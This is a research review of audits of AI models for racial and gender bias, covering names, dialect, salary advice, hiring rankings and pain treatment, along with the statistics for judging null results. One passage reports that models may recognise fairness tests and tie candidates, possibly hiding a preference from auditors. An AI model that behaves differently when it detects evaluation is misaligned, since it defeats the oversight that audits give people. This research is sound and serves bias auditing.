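| Names from Elder and Hayes (Jamal, Keisha) | 4.7% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Names from Tzioumis (Roosevelt, Hattie) | 4.7% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Conversations, two collections | 0.1% and 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.2 was four times as likely to recognise Black users as Black when their names came from one list rather than another. All these recognition rates are much lower than those for full names in some résumé audits, so an audit using these names could more easily miss a racial gap.

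But recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 suggested 8% lower salaries when the question was in African American English, even though it never labelled those users Black.

The other explanation is that cues change other things about a prompt besides the group they signal. A name adds a few words, while a conversation history raises the average length from 42 words to 182 or 288. Most histories are also more positive and polite than the questions. To summarise such differences, Tonneau and colleagues calculated a school grade level from the length of words and sentences. Conversation histories raised it by about five grades and names by a little over one, while dialect lowered it by 0.65. The type of cue explained 45% of the variation in grade level.

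They then estimated how each explanation relates to the answers, comparing only versions of the same question:

answer = *a* × (model infers Black) + *b* × (cue is Black) + *c* × (grade level) + a constant for each question

For GPT-5.2's salary advice, *a* was $1,239, *b* was $238 and *c* was −$254 per grade. The suggested salaries differed more by the race the model inferred than by the race the researchers meant to signal, and they favoured users the model took to be Black. By the same estimate, a conversation history that adds five grades would lower the suggested salary by about $1,270, whoever wrote it. Grade level significantly predicted the advice in all nine combinations of model and type of advice, and inferred race did so in seven.

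Neither coefficient isolates a cause. Grade level is also a proxy for other features that vary between conversations, including topic. In the study of real conversations by Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, topic predicted advice better than the user's group did. When a model infers "Black", the text often contains the word "Black", so *a* partly measures the effect of the label. When Tonneau and colleagues added controls for length, sentiment, politeness and sentence structure, none of GPT-5.2's coefficients for inferred race was statistically significant.

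### Dialect in earlier models

Concern about dialect goes back to models that were current before 2024. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear the same speaker use two dialects and judge the speaker's character. The researchers took tweets, such as one about bad dreams that "be feelin too real", and paired many of them with translations into standard English. Without mentioning race, they asked models what a person who says this tends to be like.

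The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

The preprint of this study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports results from hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose text was in African American English and 62.1% of those whose text was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8%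 with standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so these figures are evidence of an association between dialect and harsher judgments more than a forecast of how anyone would use a model.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training on human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the model's adjectives for them rose from −0.22 to 1.05, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt contained text in the dialect, the average for its speakers hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. A name audit run before and after such training could miss that the model still responded unfavourably to the way some members of the group write.

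Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models simply penalise informal or unusual writing, using Appalachian English and text containing random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard text could adequately explain their results. Tonneau and colleagues made no such comparison, so the dialect gaps they found could partly be a response to informality. Some of their translations also changed the spelling, as in "bruizin'", or used nicknames for cities.

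The newer results are less consistently negative. The salaries GPT-5.2 recommended were at most 0.1% lower for Black users than for White users, whichever cue signalled race, including dialect. But giving salary advice is a different task from judging a stranger's character, so this result does not show that the old associations have gone.

### What a conversation reveals

Real conversations are the most natural of these cues, because a model has one whenever a user has already sent a message, but they are also the hardest to interpret. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their own characteristics. The researchers placed each one before every question in a set about health, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, and measured how the answers of Llama 3 70B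 and Qwen3 32B changed.

For each question, they tested whether the answers differed between groups, controlling for characteristics such as age and for the type of conversation. Llama's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Differences that were consistent across all the questions were smaller. The largest salary gap was just over $400. Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users, and Llama suggested higher salaries to women than to men.

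The share of affected medical questions is high partly because Kearney and colleagues kept the health and law questions on which each model was least certain, where a cue can most easily change the answer. Nearly all the Black participants were also from Africa, so the comparison with White participants may reflect region as much as race. Tonneau and colleagues used conversations from the same collection, but only from users in the United States, and found ratios mostly close to 1. That fits the regional explanation, though they also tested different models.

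People in different groups also talk about different things, and some may state their identity outright. A comparison of the advice real users get should include these differences, because they are part of what the model responds to, but they are confounders if the aim is to show that the model responds to race. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each group and treated thousands of answers to them as separate observations, so one unusual conversation could produce a statistically significant difference between groups.

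### What else a name carries

Names also signal more than race and gender, though less obviously than conversations do. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people in the United States. On average, people assumed someone with a typically Black name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a typically White name. Hispanic names ranked lower still. When the researchers stated the person's degree, people still placed Black names in a lower class than White ones, though the gap was much smaller for graduates of an elite private university.

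This complicates the reassuring check by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that, within each racial group, names common among children of less educated mothers did no worse. Their check used the actual background of people with each name, but an employer reacts to the background the name suggests. A model may not associate the names with the same backgrounds as these survey respondents did, but auditors can test this by prompting it to rate the names.

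Names can also make people seem foreign. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, had 4,026 people rate 600 names. The raters were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen than someone with a White name. They were more likely to think that someone with an Asian surname was a citizen if the first name was English. So if a model's answers about legal rights or government benefits differ between Hispanic and White names, the difference could come from an assumption about immigration status.

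Even names from the same group differ in what they suggest about a person. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found wide variation among names of the same race and gender. The lists that Tonneau and colleagues used probably differ in the ages their names suggest. The Black names from Tzioumis include Mable and Ulysses, while those from Rosenman and colleagues include Jamarion and Tayvion. The White names differ in other ways, with Shlomo, Stavros and Gunther on one list and Bill, Chuck and Dave on another.

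Many of these distinctive names are also rare. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a century of first names in Israel's population registry. The most common names made up under 3% of all names but belonged to 91% of people. An audit that gives every name equal weight can therefore produce a very different average from one that weights names by how many people have them.

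Rare names are more likely to be split into several tokens, which might affect a model regardless of race. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of token count from that of race, using 686 names and BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about social situations in which any name would fit. For each name, they measured how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent". These measurements gave each name a profile of 736 numbers.

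They then checked whether a simple rule could tell from a profile which of two groups a name came from. If the model treated the groups alike, the rule would be right about half the time. In most comparisons it was right nearly every time, whether the groups differed in race but had the same number of tokens or differed only in the number of tokens. Matching names on either race or token length would therefore not have removed the differences linked to the other in BERT. Results for two other early models were weaker. The test shows that the profiles differ, but not that one group fares worse. Rarity may explain part of the token effect, as in Nayeem and Rafiei's experiment.

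### Does changing a name change a person's race?

These findings support an objection to name audits in general. Auditors change "Emily" to "Lakisha" to measure the effect of race, but if the change also alters what a reader assumes about class, the result mixes the two effects. Such an audit violates what social scientists call information equivalence, the condition that changing one attribute should not alter a reader's beliefs about other relevant attributes.

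An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model suggests $300 less to users it takes to be Black and $1,000 less to users it takes to be poor. Replacing a White name with a Black one raises the probability it gives to "Black" by 70 points and to "poor" by 15 points. The measured gap is:

0.70 × $300 + 0.15 × $1,000 = $210 + $150 = $360

An auditor who used names that differed in race but not in perceived class would find a gap of $210. The right figure depends on why the model assumes that the user is poor. Gautam and colleagues mention that people in Germany associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. If a name suggests poverty in that way, independently of race, the $150 comes from a confounder, and the auditor should remove it. But if the model assumes poverty because it takes the user to be Black, the $150 results from racial stereotyping, and removing it would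 hide part of the discrimination.

Auditors cannot settle this from ratings of names alone, because a low class rating for a Black name could have either source. They can get some evidence by comparing names of the same race that suggest different classes, or by stating the user's income in the prompt. Stating income may not fully work if the model still assumes a lower class for Black names, as the survey respondents did even after learning a person's degree.

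Some scholars doubt that race can be separated from its associations even in principle. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Sen and Wasow treat race as a collection of elements, such as dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour, some of which researchers can vary one at a time. On this view, a name audit measures the response to one element. Kohler-Hausmann goes further in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), arguing that race consists of social meanings and relations, so holding everything else equal would leave nothing of race to vary.

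*An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) defends the usual practice, using an audit study to argue that people's responses to such names do reflect race. Crabtree and colleagues cite it among work suggesting that signals of economic status had little influence on the people in these experiments. But this evidence is about people, and a language model may respond differently.

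An auditor may not need to isolate race. If a bank's model offers worse terms to customers named Lakisha than to otherwise identical customers named Emily, the first group loses money whether the model is reacting to race, class or the name itself. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues point out that class and other traits may act together with race to drive discrimination in real life, so a signal that combines them can be what a researcher wants to study.

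Gautam and colleagues accept research into what a model associates with a name, but reject conclusions about real people's identities based on names alone. They find it only marginally acceptable to use invented people with typically female names to study gender bias, because doing so reinforces the idea that names reveal who people are.

If the auditor is studying the response to the name, the conclusion has to be limited to that response. A gap between the results for Lakisha and Emily shows that the model responds to those names in that task, but finding no gap is little evidence of how it treats a Black user called Michael or one who writes in African American English. Deleting names would not remove a response to dialect.

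A name audit is not possible for some groups. Weeber and colleagues found no names that signal a non-binary gender, so they used unisex names, which produced no significant differences. When plain statements or conversations signalled gender instead, the models treated non-binary users differently from men or women on six of the eight tasks. An and Rudinger make a similar point about disability and sexual orientation, which names seldom reveal.

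## A test in hiring, lending and triage that found no name effect

Audits may disagree partly because they use different question formats. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, cites a study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favored women when choosing among several job candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one by one. To test how much the format matters, Lukk created 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Fourteen models judged the appeals, which carried names typical of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans.

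When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they gave minority claimants slightly higher priority than White ones, by 0.09 points for Black names, 0.06 for Hispanic names and 0.05 for Asian names. When the same models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, which could be chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. These effects are tiny. A gap of 0.067 positions is equivalent to losing one place in about 7 of every 100 rankings. But an auditor would report that the models favour Asian claimants if the audit used only ratings, and that they disfavour them if it used only rankings.

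Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, which sorts patients by urgency. They found no reversal, and no name effect met their threshold for significance.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

The applications came from *AgentFairBench*, a set of test cases by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026). Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 short profiles for each domain, which were résumés for hiring, credit files for lending and descriptions of emergency patients for triage. The profiles contain no name, pronoun, age or location, and no school or employer that hints at a demographic group. Vohra and Ravikiran paired each profile with the 40 full names that Lukk had used, five for each combination of race and gender, which produced 480 applications per domain.

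Five models judged the applications: the open models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions (whether to shortlist, approve or escalate), and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for several side experiments.

The rankings came in a transparent and a disguised version. In the transparent version, the four applications were identical except for the names, one from each racial group. In the disguised version, the applications also differed in quality, so the contrast between the names was less obvious. A single disguised ranking reveals nothing about names, because the top candidate may simply be the best. The design therefore has to balance names against applications over many rankings. Lukk used this arrangement,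 in which the numbers stand for four different appeals:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four prompts, each group has each appeal once and each position once, so neither the appeals nor the order can explain a difference between the groups' average ranks. Vohra and Ravikiran balanced their disguised rankings the same way, with four levels of quality in place of the four appeals.

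### Correcting for 36 comparisons

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In each combination of the three domains and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. If names had no effect, about two of the 36 would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

To allow for this, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if names had no effect) from smallest to largest, and compares the *k*-th one with a limit that rises with *k*:

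limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × *k* ÷ 36

The correction finds the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. For only one result to be significant, its p-value has to be below 0.0014. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after the correction.

The ratings came closest to showing a name effect. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the advantage that Lukk found. The 95% confidence interval is 0.002 to 0.092, which implies a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant on its own, but it could remain significant after the correction only if at least 30 of the 36 comparisons had p-values of 0.05 or less. The advantage in lending was almost the same size, 0.045 points, but the estimate was more precise, with an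 interval of 0.016 to 0.074. Its p-value is about 0.002, so it narrowly missed significance after the correction. In triage, the difference was 0.003 points.

"No effect" is therefore a little too strong for the ratings. The correction does not take earlier evidence into account, and Lukk's ratings and most of the newer models tested by Gao and colleagues had already suggested a small advantage for Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage in their results too, since four of the five models tended to favour Black names in hiring. Morla and colleagues found something similar with their own names and models. Scores differed significantly between groups in 4 of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt, and all four were in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, although the test used does not establish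 which group is lowest.

In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than White ones, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. An average gap as large as the 3 points that Gao and colleagues found in one model is therefore unlikely. The disguised rankings gave much less precise estimates. The estimate for Black applicants in hiring was +0.03 positions, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.20, which does not rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions.

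### When to believe a null result

A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing the two as one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. Vohra and Ravikiran tried several ways to tell them apart.

They planted gaps of known size in the disguised triage rankings and checked whether their analysis would recover them. These are the results in standard deviations:

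| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

On this scale, the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants is about 0.06. The analysis reliably detected gaps four times as large but could not distinguish gaps of the disputed size from zero. Morla and colleagues tested their own method on an easier case, a simulated model that subtracted 25 points out of 100 for names typical of Black women. The method passed, which shows that it can detect gross discrimination, but the differences they found in real models were about a tenth as large.

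A study can also report its detection limit, the smallest true effect it would have an 80% chance of finding, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. For the rankings, the limit was 0.132 positions in lending (2.8 × 0.047) and 0.232 in triage (2.8 × 0.083). A penalty of 0.067 positions would usually go undetected in both.

The strongest evidence comes from equivalence tests, which can show that an effect is smaller than a limit fixed beforehand. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing the limit on the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher then runs two tests, one to reject effects above the positive limit and one to reject effects below the matching negative limit. If each test uses a 5% threshold, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits.

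Vohra and Ravikiran set their limits at the sizes of Lukk's effects, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. Their first 150 disguised hiring rankings were too few for the second limit, so they added 600 more. With all 750, each judged by every model, the estimate for Black applicants was +0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027:

90% interval = 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to +0.052

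This lies within ±0.067, so the test rules out a penalty of the published size. For the hiring ratings, the far end of the interval was 0.084 points, just inside the limit of 0.090. The true advantage in ratings is therefore probably smaller than the one Lukk reported, but it may not be zero.

The same test could not have succeeded for rankings in the other two domains, because even with estimates of exactly zero, the 90% intervals would have been ±0.077 positions in lending and ±0.137 in triage, both wider than the limit.

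The hiring result also has a weakness, because the estimate is for Black applicants but the limit comes from Asian claimants, the only group with a clear ranking penalty in Lukk's study. Vohra and Ravikiran excluded a penalty of that size for Black applicants and report no equivalence test for Asian ones. Their main test, fixed before they collected data, has the same problem. They tested whether the effect for Black applicants reversed between rating and ranking, although Lukk had found no penalty for Black claimants in rankings. For Asian applicants in hiring, the difference between the two formats was close to zero, but the interval extended about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, enough to include a reversal like Lukk's.

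Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's appeals to their own five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions below White ones, almost exactly the published figure, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher. The intervals for both differences included zero. This is weak evidence that the two studies differ because of the aid appeals rather than the choice of models.

### Tests that models recognise

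In the transparent rankings, the models tied all four applications every time, so the rankings gave no information about preferences. Models may do this because they recognise a test for racial bias and hide a preference, an explanation Lukk considered for a similar result. When models had to divide $10,000 among identical appeals from different racial groups, the median model always split it equally. In the disguised version it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that increase may be chance, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so random differences raise the average.

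Vohra and Ravikiran added a control in which all four names came from the same group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They also showed the models their own earlier requests in a new session and asked what each request was for. Sometimes the models chose from five purposes, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias, and sometimes they answered in their own words:

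| What differed between the applications | All four tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial group of the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Racial group and quality | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models judged applications equal just as consistently when they differed only in a hobby as when they differed in race, so the ties are not specific to race. A tie is also the right answer for equally good applications, and the prompt allowed it. Recognising a fairness test may still have contributed to the ties. The models called both kinds of comparison fairness tests equally often, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of the applications' otherwise identical content.

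The multiple-choice question exaggerates how often models recognise a test. The models classified 74% of the rankings in the last row as fairness tests, although those rankings contained no racial contrast. Wording also matters in other studies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts chosen because they measure one model's recognition well can do little better than guessing on another.

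Disguising an audit is still worthwhile, because models may answer differently when its purpose is clear. Gao and Kreiss (2025) found in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* that making it clearer in the prompt that gender bias was being tested changed how models' answers were split between genders.

An option to tie or abstain can also hide a slight preference. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models that choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. One commercial model, Jev, chose "unknown" for 99.5% of questions that lacked the information needed to answer, yet the probabilities it gave the other options still leaned towards stereotypes. Vohra and Ravikiran recorded only the final ranks, so they could not have detected such a lean when a model gave a tie.

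### The advantage of being listed first

In the disguised rankings, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings was 0.049. The difference between the two could be chance, so listing order mattered about as much as any demographic effect, and possibly more.

Order can matter far more in other tasks. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models picked the better of two candidates, and swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that reordering the options changed 0% to 73% of choices, depending on the model.

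A balanced design keeps the order of applicants from affecting the racial comparison, but ordinary use has no such safeguard. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, those with surnames early in the alphabet benefit, and such surnames are more common in some groups than in others.

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because a model that has to rank identical applications must do so arbitrarily, probably by position. Lukk did not allow ties, and Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that this difference may explain part of the reversal. But when they recalculated Lukk's results, the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in the disguised rankings (0.075 positions) than in the transparent ones (0.050). In Vohra and Ravikiran's own disguised rankings, the models never tied all four applications, although they could. Allowing ties is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they found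 no penalty.

The range of quality among the applications may matter more. Lukk meant the appeals in a disguised ranking to be roughly interchangeable, so a name might change their order. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank applications from four levels of quality. A slight preference for a name will rarely move a weak application above a strong one, so their rankings may be less sensitive to names than Lukk's. The planted gaps do not test this sensitivity, because Vohra and Ravikiran added them to the rankings rather than to the models' judgements of the applicants.

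### A gap created by the applications

One side experiment nearly produced a false finding. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instructions in two ways to see whether this changed the hiring results. With the first rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. They first estimated the racial gap at −0.32 points, with an interval far from zero. An auditor could have concluded that a trivial change in wording makes models discriminate against Black applicants.

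The cause was how they had assigned names to applications. The main test paired every application with every name. In the side experiment, they saved requests by giving each of the 12 applications only some of the 40 names, and the schedule did not mix names and applications properly.

As a simplified example, suppose an auditor pairs 12 applications with 40 names by going through both lists in order and restarting each one when it runs out. Application 1 gets names 1, 13, 25 and 37, and after the list of names restarts, it gets names 9, 21 and 33. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, each application gets only every fourth name. If the list of names repeats the order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, application 1 always has a White name and application 2 always has a Black one. Comparing races then also means comparing different applications.

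Vohra and Ravikiran found the problem by looking up how the models had rated the same applications under the original wording. The ones now assigned to Black names had averaged 2.96, and the ones assigned to White names 3.39:

gap with the new wording: 3.01 − 3.43 = −0.42

gap already present between the applications: 2.96 − 3.39 = −0.43

In ratings of the same applications, the rewording changed the racial gap by only −0.01 points. The gap again changed by 0.01 points when the experiment was repeated with an equal share of each group's names on every application.

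Paired prompts are meant to prevent this problem, but it can return whenever an auditor saves money by testing only some of the combinations. Choosing names at random would have helped, but with only 12 applications they could still have ended up unbalanced. The safest check is to compare the average quality of the applications each group received, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

### Mild names and short profiles

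The study tested only names, using ones that Lukk had selected because survey respondents rated them as similarly competent and hard-working, such as Emily Johnson, Marcus Jefferson, Elizabeth Lopez and Kevin Chen. This makes it easier to attribute a gap to race, but it may also remove part of the discrimination that an audit looks for. If a model marks applicants down because it associates their names with low competence, an audit is less likely to detect this when it uses names that people rate as equally competent. Vohra and Ravikiran also did not check whether the models recognised the group that each name was meant to signal.

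The study used only twelve profiles per domain, which is a small sample however many requests each profile received. Leaving out any one profile changed the main results by at most 0.02 standard deviations, so no single profile explains the findings. But Morla and colleagues deliberately made some profiles clearly strong and others clearly weak, which leaves fewer close decisions that a name could change. Triage is the weakest test of the three. A clinician who reviewed the profiles for the study objected that triage assigns priorities and does not reject patients, so a yes-or-no question misrepresents the task.

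The prompts also lacked an employer and a job description. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, adding realistic details of that kind brought large gaps back. Reasoning was off for every model except Gemini, which does not allow turning it off and ran at its lowest reasoning setting. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning reduces the effect.

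Providers can also change a model after an audit. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide whether to invest in startups, and repeated the test a year later. Only one of the four models from the first round was still available under the same name and by the same route. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth.

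## Pain treatment: telling a name effect from random variation

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. If an auditor swaps a patient's name and the prescription changes, the name may not be the cause. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models on patients in pain. They gave each patient eight identities and also measured how often the models changed their answers when the prompt stayed the same.

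### Why pain is a hard test

Clinicians have to judge pain from what patients say and do, since no scan or blood test measures it, and this leaves room for assumptions about the patients. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia* (Brunson, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined 4.78 million American ambulance records of injured patients. Among patients who rated their pain at 7 or more out of 10, the odds of getting an opioid or ketamine were 0.53 times as high for Black patients as for comparable White patients. If 40% of the White patients got one of these drugs, about 26% of the comparable Black patients would. The records don't show what caused the gap, and 15.6% of them did not include the patient's race.

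One possible cause of a name effect is the belief that Black people feel less pain than White people. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found this belief among Americans, including nurses. Its experiments traced the belief more to assumptions about status and hardship than to race itself. Typically Black names could trigger the same belief, since people also associate them with a lower social class.

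A model could learn this pattern from text about American medicine, but earlier tests gave conflicting results on whether models do. According to Young and Matthews, Logé and colleagues found differences in treatment between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Cameron Young and colleagues, a separate team, found none in GPT-4 and Gemini. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro to repeat an experiment originally run on 222 medical trainees. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race overall. But trainees and models that endorsed more false beliefs about biological differences between races were less likely to give the Black patient a high rating. The size of that effect is very uncertain, with an odds ratio anywhere from 0.01 to 0.64.

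### Eight versions of each patient

Young and Matthews's first study used four open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and six short cases, such as a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. The researchers asked each model to act as an emergency physician, rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10, and choose a class of painkiller, up to a strong opioid. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Because models may respond differently to a label than to a name, some prompts stated the patient's race and gender ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), while others gave only a name and age. The researchers used two names for each combination of race and gender, such as Lakisha Washington and Tamika Jefferson for Black women. They compared the responses for each other combination with those for the White man.

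The pilot cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the models repeated that number in every response, and the other two repeated it in 83% and 61% of theirs. An audit with such cases would have found no bias in the models' ratings, because the models were mostly copying the patient's. Young and Matthews replaced the patient's rating with a description of the patient's behaviour, such as pacing the room.

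The second study used 24 configurations of 17 models (a configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting). All 24 configurations judged the same six cases, and 17 of them also judged 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. In these cases, the model decides whether to offer an opioid and, if so, whether the dose should be low or high. The names came from Q-Pain's lists, with ten for each identity. The proprietary models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are small models from 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

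### No difference survived, but some could have gone undetected

None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons between identities survived correction for the number of tests, but that total overstates how thorough the search was. Nearly half of the comparisons (672) came from the six short cases. With six cases, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which requires every case to point in the same direction. That result could survive the correction only if at least 867 of the 1,386 comparisons had p-values that low or lower. The 50 Q-Pain cases therefore provide nearly all the evidence.

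With a milder correction, applied separately within each configuration, six differences remained significant. All six came from Q-Pain cases that stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients. In four, the pain rating was 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than the White man's. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid about 10 percentage points more often. No difference between names remained significant, even with this milder correction.

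Equivalence tests on the Q-Pain cases give stronger evidence about the pain ratings, ruling out differences of more than about a quarter of a point. The opioid results are less certain. In the first study, the intervals for strong opioids extended to about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a gap as large as the one between 40% and 26%. The Q-Pain results rule out gaps of more than about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid, and gaps of more than 10 in most comparisons.

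The Q-Pain cases also left little room for a name to change the answer. In all 50, the clinician's reference answer is to offer the opioid at the low dose. Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to the White man at least 95% of the time.

Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. When the prompt stated race and sex, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of responses, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%. The same Gemma weights recommended it in 31% of responses when a commercial provider ran them at higher numerical precision, though the software and prompt format also differed. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient's dose more than the patient's name does. These differences between models are not discrimination, because they affect patients of every group.

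### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is run again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured it for a clinical agent, a model that handles a patient in several steps, from triage to prescribing. They ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and recorded six yes-or-no actions. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 patients and six actions gave 4,320 comparisons. The action differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

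The floor varied between actions. It was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, a legal category that includes opioids. The second figure may be high because the prompt included no criteria for caution, so the agent could have interpreted the question differently each time. The decision whether to prescribe any opioid differed in only 2.5% of pairs, so the 17.9% doesn't show that opioid audits are especially noisy. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so an auditor cannot assume that a floor measured for one model or decision applies to another.

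Suppose an audit changes the patient's name and the action changes in 10% of pairs. With a floor of 8.7%, most of those changes would have happened even with the same name, so the result doesn't show that one patient in ten gets different care because of their name. The excess over the floor is only 1.3 percentage points. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the 10% is also 1.3 points, so the excess could easily be chance. The floor is itself an estimate, with a 95% interval from 5.6% to 11.7%.

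It would also be wrong to conclude that the name has no effect. If a model says yes with probability *p*₁ under one name and *p*₂ under another, the expected share of pairs that differ is:

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) = average of the two floors + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The change rate rises with the square of the name's effect, so a large effect barely raises it. A name that changed the probability of the action by 11.4 points for every patient would raise the change rate 1.3 points above what random variation produces (0.114² ≈ 0.013). A 10% change rate is therefore poor evidence both for and against bias.

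The direction of the changes is more informative. At a rate of 10%, 50 of 500 pairs would differ. If 25 favour each name, there is no overall gap. If 38 favour one name and 12 the other, the gap is 26 in 500, or 5.2 percentage points, and chance would rarely produce such a split. The net rate that Eloundou and colleagues used for ChatGPT works the same way.

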